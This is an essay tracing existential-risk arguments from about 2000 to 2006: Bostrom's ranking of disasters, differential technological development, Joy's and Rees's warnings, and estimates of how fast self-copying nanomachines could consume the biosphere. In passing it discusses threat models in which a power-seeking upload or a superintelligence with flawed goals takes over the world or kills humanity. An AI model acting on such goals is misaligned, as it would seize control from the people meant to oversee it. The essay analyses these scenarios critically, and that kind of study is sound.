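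*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gave the better-known version of this idea, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Neither machine acts out of hatred for people. In a footnote to the earlier paper, Bostrom called the chance of extermination in an ordinary war against robots of roughly human ability extremely small, though the idea was common in the mass media. Few films end with everybody dying suddenly and without warning, and he suspected that people overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make good stories.

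### What the ranking can show

Bostrom lists nanotechnology twice among the bangs and superintelligence once. Misuse of nanotechnology alone ranks above superintelligence, and including accidents can only widen the gap. Nanotechnology therefore worried Bostrom more as a cause of sudden extinction.

Machine intelligence dominates the shrieks, so Bostrom was not necessarily more worried about nanotechnology overall. The upload that takes over the world comes first in that class and a flawed superintelligence second. Even the third entry, a repressive world government, could arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Nanotechnology appears in this class only as something the upload might perfect after taking over. Bostrom thought shrieks had a substantial probability but did not compare them individually with bangs.

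Bostrom's ranking is compatible with either nanotechnology or superintelligence having the higher total probability. Suppose, using invented figures that follow his order, that misuse of nanotechnology has a probability of 6%, nanotechnology accidents 2%, and a superintelligence that kills everyone 4%. Among the shrieks, suppose the upload has 4% and a flawed superintelligence 3%. Nanotechnology then totals 8%, while superintelligence totals 7% without the upload and 11% with it. There is a good case for including the upload, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open what kind of hardware or tissue the intellect runs on. If the two shrieks had only 1% each, nanotechnology would be ahead with or without the upload.

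The line between the classes is also blurred. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct, but a superintelligence that killed every human would itself be intelligent and would have come from Earth. Under a strict reading, the scenario in which a superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculator would therefore not count as a bang. Bostrom listed the same programming mistake in both classes without saying how he divided the probability between them, so superintelligence's fourth place partly reflects how much of the danger he counted elsewhere.

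This risk also overlaps with nanotechnology. A superintelligence would need some way of rearranging matter to rebuild the solar system, and Bostrom expected it to develop mature molecular manufacturing quickly. The machines that killed people might then be much the same as those in the first entry on the list, except that a superintelligence would have wanted them built.

Cremer and Kemp distrust such rankings. They argue that researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone end up favouring speculative dangers, because nobody can yet rule out the mechanisms, and that the resulting priorities reflect the researchers' imagination and biases. They would rather ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, including indirectly, by weakening societies or causing other failures. Their criticism of rankings is fair when applied to Bostrom's list of bangs, since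 no reader could reproduce the order from the reasons he gives. But their own question would be easier to answer for climate change than for assemblers or superintelligence, because it would still require guessing how machines that nobody had built would behave.

### The floor of 25 per cent

Bostrom described two ways of estimating the total risk. The direct way is to assign a probability to each disaster, add the probabilities, and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. This works if each probability is the chance that a particular disaster is the one that ruins humanity's future. Bostrom did not publish such a sum.

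The indirect way is to reason from general features of the world, such as the absence of visible alien civilisations. At least one extremely improbable step must lie between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space. If that step is still to come, humanity will probably fail at it. But Bostrom pointed out that it could easily lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of the first self-copying molecules or of sexual reproduction, so the argument gave only weak guidance. He also set aside the doomsday argument, on which Leslie had relied.

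After reviewing all this, he wrote that in his subjective opinion an estimate "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He attached no date to the figure, which covers all four classes, including futures in which people live on in a stagnant or badly organised world. Leslie's 30% was for extinction alone, within five centuries, so the similarity between the two numbers means little.

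The floor barely constrains the probability of nanotechnology misuse in particular. If bangs made up 20 points of the total, the misuse of nanotechnology, as the highest-ranked of the eleven, would account for at least one-eleventh of that, or 1.8%, and could account for nearly all of it. Anyone who accepted both the floor and the ranking could therefore put its probability anywhere between about 2% and about 20%.

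Bostrom would have recommended taking the subject very seriously even if the probability were 1%, so he did not think his policies depended on the exact figure. He proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Following this rule requires comparing whole sequences of events, because a policy that reduces one danger may increase another.

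### Differential technological development

Like Drexler and Vinge, Bostrom doubted that a ban could stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation could be fatal with replicators that can survive in the wild. He argued that people could instead influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. His approach, which he called differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, governments should speed up work on vaccines, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, they should have defences in place before many countries can build the weapons.

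Bostrom wanted a coalition of states to enforce that order. If a laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and other laboratories were close behind, the coalition would restrict what anyone could do with assemblers, and monitor compliance thoroughly, until defences were ready. It would first put pressure on countries that refused to join. If that failed, it would use force, even against a country that had not attacked anybody.

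Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban, like a door lock, can be useful even if it doesn't stop the most determined people. Nielsen adds that a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public attitudes, and suggests that opponents of nuclear power made some kinds of reactor too expensive to develop without getting them banned.

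The historical record supports both of them to some extent. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority makes and enforces the decision. In 1995, governments agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want a technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight, and Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective. Assemblers would be about the worst case for a ban, because anyone who had one could use it to make more.

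Favouring protective technologies also requires people to agree on which ones are protective. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Although such a shield seems purely defensive, many analysts warned that a country safe from retaliation would be more tempted to strike first. Drexler's active shields against hostile replicators raise the same problem. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would help governments enforce rules, whereas Nielsen expects that by default it will increase risk.

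Other cases are easy to classify. Sandberg cites quantum-resistant encryption, which engineers are trying to put into use before anyone has a quantum computer that can break existing encryption. The threat is specific, the remedy acts on it directly, and the new encryption is no use for attacking anyone. Superintelligence, Bostrom's most ambitious candidate for acceleration, was much harder to classify.

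### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom argued that superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could reduce many other risks. The next year he made the case more fully, arguing that superintelligence might spare humanity the danger from nanotechnology if it came first, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive that and then face superintelligence as well. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave his own version of the argument in the 2008 volume.

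The argument has four premises, the last of which Bostrom left unstated:

- Somebody will probably build superintelligence sooner or later, so people will have to take that gamble whatever happens with nanotechnology.
- A superintelligence that turned out well could remove the danger from nanotechnology.
- Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.
- Superintelligence is not much more dangerous if it comes early.

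Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of existential disaster and superintelligence a 30% risk. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving it and then a 70% chance of surviving superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the total risk is 44%, which is 14 percentage points higher than if superintelligence comes first.

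The table shows what happens when one relaxes the assumptions. In every row, superintelligence carries a 30% risk if it comes second.

| Assumption | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 30% | 44% |
| An early arrival raises the risk from superintelligence to 40% | 40% | 44% |
| A good superintelligence removes only half the risk from nanotechnology | 37% | 44% |
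| Both of these changes | 46% | 44% |
| All four premises hold, but nanotechnology carries only a 2% risk | 30% | 31.4% |

The argument still holds after either of the first two changes alone, but not after both together. The last row matters even more for what happened later, because the benefit of putting superintelligence first is roughly proportional to the danger from nanotechnology. That benefit nearly disappears for anyone who stops worrying about replicators. With a 2% risk from nanotechnology, the order no longer matters if an early arrival makes superintelligence just 1.4 percentage points more dangerous.

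Cremer and Kemp reject the assumption that advanced technology is inevitable. They complain that people who study existential risk recommend research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. If people could do without superintelligence for good, they would face only the 20% risk from nanotechnology in the example, which is better than 30%. Sandberg's conditions suggest that this would be difficult, since so many people want what AI can do. Nielsen notes that the most advanced systems take enormous teams and resources, which ought to help a regulator, but that small teams can often outdo them a few years later. A ban might therefore delay superintelligence by years or decades and still fail in the end. Even so, the claim that superintelligence will arrive "sooner or later" is a reason to prepare for it rather than to hurry it.

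Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence would offer protection by speeding up research on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous interval between the first replicators and an adequate defence. Nielsen replies that this is not obvious, because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Much depends on how many superintelligences there are. Bostrom thought the first might well have no rival and be able to thwart anyone who opposed it. If it was friendly, it could prevent people from building replicators. But if several hostile governments each had one, they could also design better replicators, and the arms race that Gubrud feared would go faster. The premise that superintelligence would protect people is much more plausible if one machine controls everything, but that is also when a mistake about its goals would do the most damage.

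Bostrom mentioned one exception to the claim that nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. Nanotechnology would greatly help with uploading, and some people might prefer to reach superintelligence by enhancing human minds. This exception is weak, because the same paper puts a power-hungry upload at the top of its list of shrieks. His plan for controlling assemblers provides a better one. A coalition of states that had monitored every assembler in the world for years would have inspectors, treaties and some practice in restraining a dangerous technology, all of which might help it control AI. Suppose this experience reduced the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 10%. The total risk with nanotechnology first would then be 28%, slightly lower than with superintelligence first. Because of Drexler's loop, however, assemblers could bring superintelligence before the coalition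 was ready for it.

The unstated premise about timing is the most doubtful, because people who get superintelligence early have had less time to learn how to make it safe. Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 analysis by a group that advises on charitable giving, tried to compare this drawback with the benefit of getting superintelligence early. It used the median answers from a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, which put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 points from advanced AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, each year of delay adds about 0.16 points to the risk of extinction. The model also assumes that safe AI would reduce all these other risks to almost nothing.

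Hurrying AI by five years would then remove about 0.8 points of other risk, so it would be worth doing unless it raised the risk from AI from 5% to more than about 5.8%. If halving the risk from AI takes twenty years of research, each lost year of research adds 0.125 points, and hurrying is slightly safer. If it takes ten years, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and hurrying is more dangerous. Nobody knew which estimate was closer to the truth, and Open Philanthropy considered the net effect unclear.

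Its analysis also counts against Bostrom's "as soon as possible". If advanced AI was going to arrive in 2050 and molecular manufacturing in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would do nothing about the danger from molecular manufacturing, because AI was already going to come first. The order of arrival is a reason to hurry only if nanotechnology might otherwise arrive before AI. Beyond that, the case for speed has to rest on dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war and disease.

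By 2024 Nielsen found the passage on superintelligence remarkable and suspected that few people would still count work on it as a way of reducing risk. But he thought it at least plausible that superintelligence would prove essential for protecting humanity from other technologies. Sandberg says the ordering argument is still widely debated.

Bostrom returned to timing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and again in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which drops the assumption that the danger is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. In a simple model he describes there, people should keep waiting as long as the chance of success is growing proportionally faster than background danger is reducing their chance of surviving to see it. If another year of research would raise the chance of success from 70% to 71%, for instance, waiting is worthwhile unless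 the risk of some other catastrophe that year is above about 1.4%.

Bostrom's own models allow for faster progress on safety once researchers can test the finished system. For many settings of the models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause before full use, often for some months or a few years. The models measure the life expectancy of people already alive, who could also die of old age during a delay. They therefore don't settle his 2002 question about the whole future of intelligent life, which he left for later work.

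## Bill Joy and Martin Rees on the power of small groups, 2000 to 2003

Two years before Bostrom published his ranking, the computer scientist Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote about the same technologies for a far larger audience in *Wired*. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that individuals and small groups would soon be able to do damage that had previously required the resources of a state. Three years later, Rees made this the central worry of *Our Final Century*, though he was more worried about biology than about nanomachines or robots.

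### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots, and gave Joy part of a forthcoming book that presented this as a kind of utopia. The book also quoted a gloomier forecast, in which people leave so many decisions to machines that turning them off would be suicide. The forecast was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends, but Joy reluctantly saw some merit in it.

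He found a similar forecast in *Robot*, a later book by Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined North and South America, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all of those marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to humans by driving the price of energy and space above what humans could afford. He added that taxes on the robot industries might support people comfortably for a long time.

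Joy had admired *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, which seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", but no assembler was built in that time. This second conclusion was much weaker than the first, because a working molecular switch does not show that a machine can put other molecules in chosen positions.

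Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the label GNR for two reasons. The first was that their products could copy themselves, so one robot or engineered organism could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and there a message that copies itself can at worst disable machines or bring down a network. He expected uncontrolled copying in the physical world to do far more harm.

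Joy's second reason was that the new technologies would require neither rare materials nor large facilities, and that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually been large operations. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed most of the older weapons in their own laboratories.

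The two properties are most dangerous in combination. A person working alone can make only a small amount of something, but that is enough if it multiplies by itself. An engineered disease fits this description well, and Joy took his example from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist driven insane by the murder of his family releases a contagious disease. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. The argument also applies to nanotechnology, but only after somebody has built the first assembler, which might take a very large project.

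The concern about small groups applies least well to robots. Joy feared that robots would outcompete people, or that people who merged with them would lose their humanity, and neither outcome requires a malicious individual with a small laboratory. The danger comes partly from self-copying, since Joy thought it only a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species. But people could become as dependent on machines as Kaczynski predicted even if every machine were built in an ordinary factory.

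### Relinquishment and the replies

Joy reported Leslie's estimate of the risk of human extinction as "at least 30 percent", and Kurzweil, a self-confessed optimist, gave humanity only a better than even chance of survival. Joy rejected two proposed solutions. Moving into space would leave most of humanity behind, and the same problems might follow the emigrants. Drexler's active shields might malfunction, as an immune system does in an autoimmune disease, and attack the biosphere they were supposed to protect.

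That left what Joy called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the technologies that were too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The United States had reasoned that they took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy. International treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. For the new technologies, inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, both online and on site. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

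The precedent is less encouraging than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and went on developing biological weapons in secret. If, as Joy argued, knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction, relinquishment is more urgent but also harder to enforce, since inspectors can find factories much more easily than they can detect knowledge. Joy himself wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied and can't be taken back once they are out.

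The philosopher Max More pressed this point in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so More saw no prospect of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that people badly wanted. He thought voluntary relinquishment was a utopian fantasy and enforced relinquishment a frightening dystopia. (Bostrom's later proposal, to change the order in which technologies arrive, was meant to avoid having to choose between them.)

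Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000), the chief scientist of Xerox and a researcher at Berkeley, objected in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that Joy considered technology but ignored society. They recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had since greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetic engineering was already meeting similar resistance. Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers were boycotting modified food.

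Brown and Duguid also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Their example from nanotechnology has some credibility because Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked with them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They accepted that computer simulations had shown molecular devices to be possible in theory. But nobody had explained in any detail how to get from the simulations to a working system, and they thought useful systems were probably decades away.

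Brown and Duguid were much less accurate about robots. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. That judgement no longer holds, because computers now learn from examples and hold fluent conversations. A reader in 2000 who trusted them would have been right to expect slow progress on assemblers but badly unprepared for AI.

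Their main argument also does not fully address Joy's worry about a fanatic. Boycotts and regulators can stop a company that needs customers and planning permission, but a fanatic needs neither. Social resistance might still help indirectly, by delaying the industry whose tools the fanatic would use. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) agreed that self-replication posed a profound challenge but maintained that prophets with tunnel vision exaggerate threats and overlook solutions.

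Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the technology and wrote that he often defended Joy against sceptics, who in his view underestimated exponential progress. But he disagreed with Joy about giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from a trend towards smaller parts across all of engineering, so there was no single project to stop. He thought a broad ban would push the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also deny people with cancer treatments that biotechnology might have given them.

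He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would follow guidelines from Drexler's Foresight Institute and refrain from building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Merkle had also suggested a "Broadcast Architecture", in which a replicator has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer and can't multiply if it is cut off. Regulators, technical defences and police surveillance would provide further protection.

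These restrictions are attractive because they rule out very little that is useful. Machines in a factory, for example, don't need to survive in a forest. But the restrictions don't stop somebody who wants a weapon and ignores the guidelines, and Kurzweil conceded that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions. Fine-grained relinquishment is therefore most useful against accidents with nanotechnology and least useful against a deliberately released virus.

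Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people could manage such dangers. People had at first feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage was much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and communications. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill. They might, but an average is the wrong measure of this danger. Programmers learned to deal with computer viruses by recovering from thousands of attacks, and there may be no chance to learn from the first failure with a replicator that can kill everyone.

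In his 2005 talk *Is this our final century?*, Rees said he did not share all of Joy's worries about robots taking over. He called fine-grained relinquishment "absurdly naive", partly because any scientific discovery has benign consequences as well as dangerous ones. He credited the idea to Joy, but the phrase came from Kurzweil's reply to Joy, who had wanted to relinquish much more.

### *Our Final Century*

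Rees was a cosmologist at Cambridge and Britain's Astronomer Royal. His book came out in the United States as *Our Final Hour* (2003) and has a prologue, twelve chapters and an epilogue. The page counts below are for the American edition.

| Chapter | Main subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Shock | New technologies, including some that may change human beings | 16 |
| The Doomsday Clock | Nuclear weapons | 16 |
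| Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error | New weapons and accidents, especially biological ones | 20 |
| Perpetrators and Palliatives | Who might cause a disaster, and possible protections | 12 |
| Slowing Science Down? | Whether to restrain research | 16 |
| Baseline Natural Hazards | Asteroids and other natural disasters | 10 |
| Human Threats to Earth | Environmental damage | 16 |
| Extreme Risks: A Pascalian Wager | Dangerous physics experiments | 20 |
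| The Doomsday Philosophers | The doomsday argument | 6 |
| The last three chapters | The future of science, life in the universe and space travel | 44 |

Nuclear weapons and physics experiments each have a chapter, but nanomachines and superintelligent machines do not. After a warning about engineered airborne viruses, the prologue mentions in half a sentence that both "may even one day" threaten people. "Technology Shock" opens by stating that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans ever make. Good had written that it would be the last invention people *need* ever make, and leaving out "need" makes the sentence sound much more like a threat.

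Later in the prologue, Rees asked how to balance the benefits of "genetics, robotics, or nanotechnology" against a smaller risk of utter disaster. Joy had warned about the same three technologies. Rees described some of the new threats as already present and others as still conjectural.

The space Rees gave a risk is a poor guide to its probability, however. Some people had worried that smashing atoms together with enough force might start a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth, or even tear the fabric of space. Rees put the odds against such an accident at a billion to one or longer, according to the South China Morning Post profile *Doomsday prophet places bet against odds*. He gave the subject twenty pages because it raises an awkward question about who should decide whether to run an experiment. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing the roughly six billion people then alive amounts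 to six deaths on average, before counting anyone not yet born. A physicist might accept that risk for the sake of knowledge, but everyone else would be exposed to it without having agreed.

### Error and terror

Rees divided the new dangers into terror, meaning deliberate harm such as an attack with an engineered virus, and error, meaning accidents such as a laboratory releasing a pathogen or a disastrous software fault. He thought errors could happen even in well-regulated institutions. Drexler and Bostrom had similarly separated accidents with nanotechnology from its misuse, and both worried more about misuse. With a contagious disease, the difference matters less to the victims, because the pathogen spreads in the same way whether it was released accidentally or deliberately.

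The difference between error and terrorism matters to anyone trying to prevent a disaster, because better containment reduces error but does little to stop a terrorist. Preparing for an attack can also make error more likely. Scientists developing vaccines and treatments may have to handle the pathogens an attacker might use, and each additional laboratory is another place where an accident could happen.

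Both dangers grow with the number of people who can cause a catastrophe. During the Cold War, a few leaders controlled the weapons that could destroy civilisation, and the threat of retaliation gave them a reason not to use them. Rees imagined a world with millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in a given year, through malice, madness or a mistake, the annual risk is about 0.1% with a thousand people and about 63% with a million. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter people who want to die, and it can't prevent mistakes.

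The arithmetic depends on the weapon working for everyone who tried it. Rees conceded that such a situation might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very tall house of cards. He was more confident about a smaller danger, that perhaps within a decade a few individuals would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks so far. They would not need to belong to an organised network, since one misfit with the mentality of a computer-virus writer could be enough.

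### Even odds for civilisation

In the book's best-known sentence, Rees gave "our present civilisation on Earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. Spread evenly over the 97 years remaining, a 50% risk comes to about 0.7% a year. Rees did not derive the figure from separate estimates for each danger. In the Independent, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* called the figure eye-catching but "pretty much guesswork". The diplomat and environmentalist Sir Crispin Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, had more faith than Rees in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognised the problems.

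Rees's 50% is the chance that civilisation collapses, not that humanity goes extinct. A collapse could leave hundreds of millions of people alive, and their descendants might rebuild civilisation. Rees wrote in the New Statesman in 2014 that he had not thought people would wipe themselves out. If one collapse in ten led to extinction (an invented figure), a 50% chance of collapse would mean a 5% chance of extinction from that cause. Rees's figure therefore isn't comparable with Leslie's 30%, which covers extinction over five centuries, or with Bostrom's 25%, which leaves out any collapse from which humanity recovers.

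Many people have nevertheless read the figure as the odds of human extinction. The title encouraged this reading, and one version of the British subtitle was "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". The American publisher's description of *Our Final Hour* gave humanity "a mere 50/50 chance of surviving", and Publishers Weekly took the book to be about the extinction of mankind. *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) repeats the mistake by presenting the figure as humanity's chance of getting through the century.

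### The bet on a biological disaster

Rees bet $1,000 on the danger that worried him most. On Long Bets, a website for long-range predictions, he predicted that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Ostertag, who set out the terms on his blog, notes that casualties would ideally include the dead and people who needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths. Rees told the South China Morning Post that he hoped to lose but expected to win.

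The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017. He argued that people overestimate the odds of a disaster when they can easily imagine it, which resembles Bostrom's suspicion of scenarios that make good stories. According to Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, Covid-19 had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The pandemic was easily large enough to meet the terms of the bet, and it began before the deadline. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker would win if it had passed to people from an animal.

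Neither had foreseen that the cause of such an event might remain in doubt, so they had no rule for deciding who had won. They discussed the problem in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), and agreed on a test in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they had borrowed the test from the forecasting website Metaculus.

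By early December 2024 none of the eleven had made such a statement, and Ridley expected Rees to pay $400 to charity. No agency on the list is known to have ruled in the few weeks that remained, so Pinker won by the agreed test. Ridley thought this was the wrong result, since several of the agencies had taken no position and the Chinese one was never likely to blame a Chinese laboratory. Pinker acknowledged that winning would not resolve the scientific question, and he himself put the probability of a leak at 60%. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, favoured a natural origin in a 2026 survey reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*.

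Even a clear answer would have tested only part of Rees's case. If the virus did escape, he was right about error, but the pandemic would still not be evidence about terrorists. A million casualties is also about one person in 8,000, and Covid-19 killed many more than a million people without bringing down civilisation.

### Reviews and later views

Reviewers mostly took biology to be the book's main subject. The Independent's reviewer wrote that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most, and thought he offered few solutions. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, found the book lucid, calm and deeply disquieting, and summarised its threats as error and terror in "the nuclear, biological and environmental spheres", with no mention of machines. Publishers Weekly instead opened its review with runaway nanomachines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, by the nanotechnology researcher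 Robert Freitas, had already examined the technical question of whether such machines could overrun the Earth.

In his later writing, Rees put more weight on how easily a modern society might break down. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, he compared a future pandemic with the Black Death, which almost halved the population of some English villages without stopping them from functioning. He thought modern society might start to break down as soon as hospitals overflowed, which could happen when the disease had killed well under 1% of the population. He also discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Such experiments are meant to help fight disease, but they can create the risk of error. In 2012 researchers had shown that it was surprisingly easy to make a virus both more virulent and more transmissible, and the United States government later stopped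 funding such work.

By the time of *On the Future* (2018), Rees was predicting a "bumpy ride" through the century. In an interview about the book, CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, he said that people would be lucky to escape at least some catastrophic setbacks. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he helped to found at Cambridge.) The book begins with nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental pressures, then turns to biotechnology, and then to robotics and AI. It has sections on jobs and on whether machines will reach human-level intelligence, but none on nanotechnology.

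## Whether runaway nanomachines were a credible threat, 2000 to 2006

Bostrom, Joy and Rees took the physics of runaway nanomachines largely from other people. Between 2000 and 2006, engineers, chemists and two official committees examined more closely whether molecular manufacturing is possible, whether it is likely to cause an accident, and whether people could use it to make weapons. These questions need separate answers, since an engineer who thinks accidents are very unlikely may still fear weapons.

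### The arithmetic of replication

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints a passage from *Engines of Creation* in which Drexler asks readers to imagine a single replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. He supposes that it contains a billion atoms and can place a million atoms per second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The copies would also copy themselves, doubling the population every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion replicators, and in less than a day they would weigh a ton.

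Extending this to the whole living world requires two masses, which Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated. ("Ecophagy", his preferred word for what grey goo would do, means eating the environment.) He put the smallest plausible replicator at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At Drexler's pace:

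number of doublings = log₂(5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 111

time = 111 × 1,000 seconds ≈ 31 hours

The machines would do nearly all the damage in the last few hours. After 24 hours they would weigh about 170,000 tonnes, roughly one thirty-millionth of the mass of all living matter, and they would consume the rest in the next seven hours. Releasing a million machines instead of one would skip only the first 20 doublings, which would shorten the process by five and a half hours.

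This calculation assumes that every copy has raw materials and energy within reach, that no machine wears out, and that waste heat disappears. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that real replicators would probably break down after a limited number of copies, but this alone would not slow growth much. If each machine made two copies and then stopped, the population would still grow by a factor of about 1.6 every 1,000 seconds, and the 31 hours would become about 45. Raw materials, distance and heat are more serious obstacles.

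### Food, distance and heat

Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, considered where replicators could get materials and energy. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, which they would need as a building material, and they could also burn it for energy. The Earth's crust is only about 0.03% carbon and contains very little usable energy, so replicators could consume living matter but not the crust. Some designs of the time also needed far more sulphur than living things contain. This could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer might avoid the problem by choosing other materials.

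Distance would slow an accident much more than an attack. An accident would normally start in one place, and machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from there. If an attacker scattered them evenly over a million sites, they would need only about 40 minutes.

The most important limit in Freitas's analysis was heat. He assumed the machines would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, so converting the whole biosphere would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, this is roughly 5% of the heat the Earth receives from the Sun. Because a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by a little over 1%, or about 4°C, to get rid of the extra heat. Freitas thought climatologists would notice a change of that size almost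 immediately.

Machines that copied themselves faster would heat the planet more and be easier to detect. The table gives Freitas's figures for the last and slowest round of copying, converted into everyday units. His simplified model of Earth starts at 8°C.

| Highest average temperature of the Earth's surface | Minimum time if machines waste 100 megajoules per kilogram | Minimum time if they waste 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
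|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks | About an hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The reassuring figure of 20 months depends on the machines being inefficient. Drexler had calculated that molecular machines might in theory waste a thousandth as much energy (last column), but Freitas knew of no design that could do this. Plants, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and he thought early machines were unlikely to do much better, particularly if they had to digest every kind of living thing. That guess is sensible, but it doesn't limit what later machines could do. McCluskey (2000), writing on a mailing list, questioned whether waste heat had to slow the goo down and thought he saw three ways around the problem.

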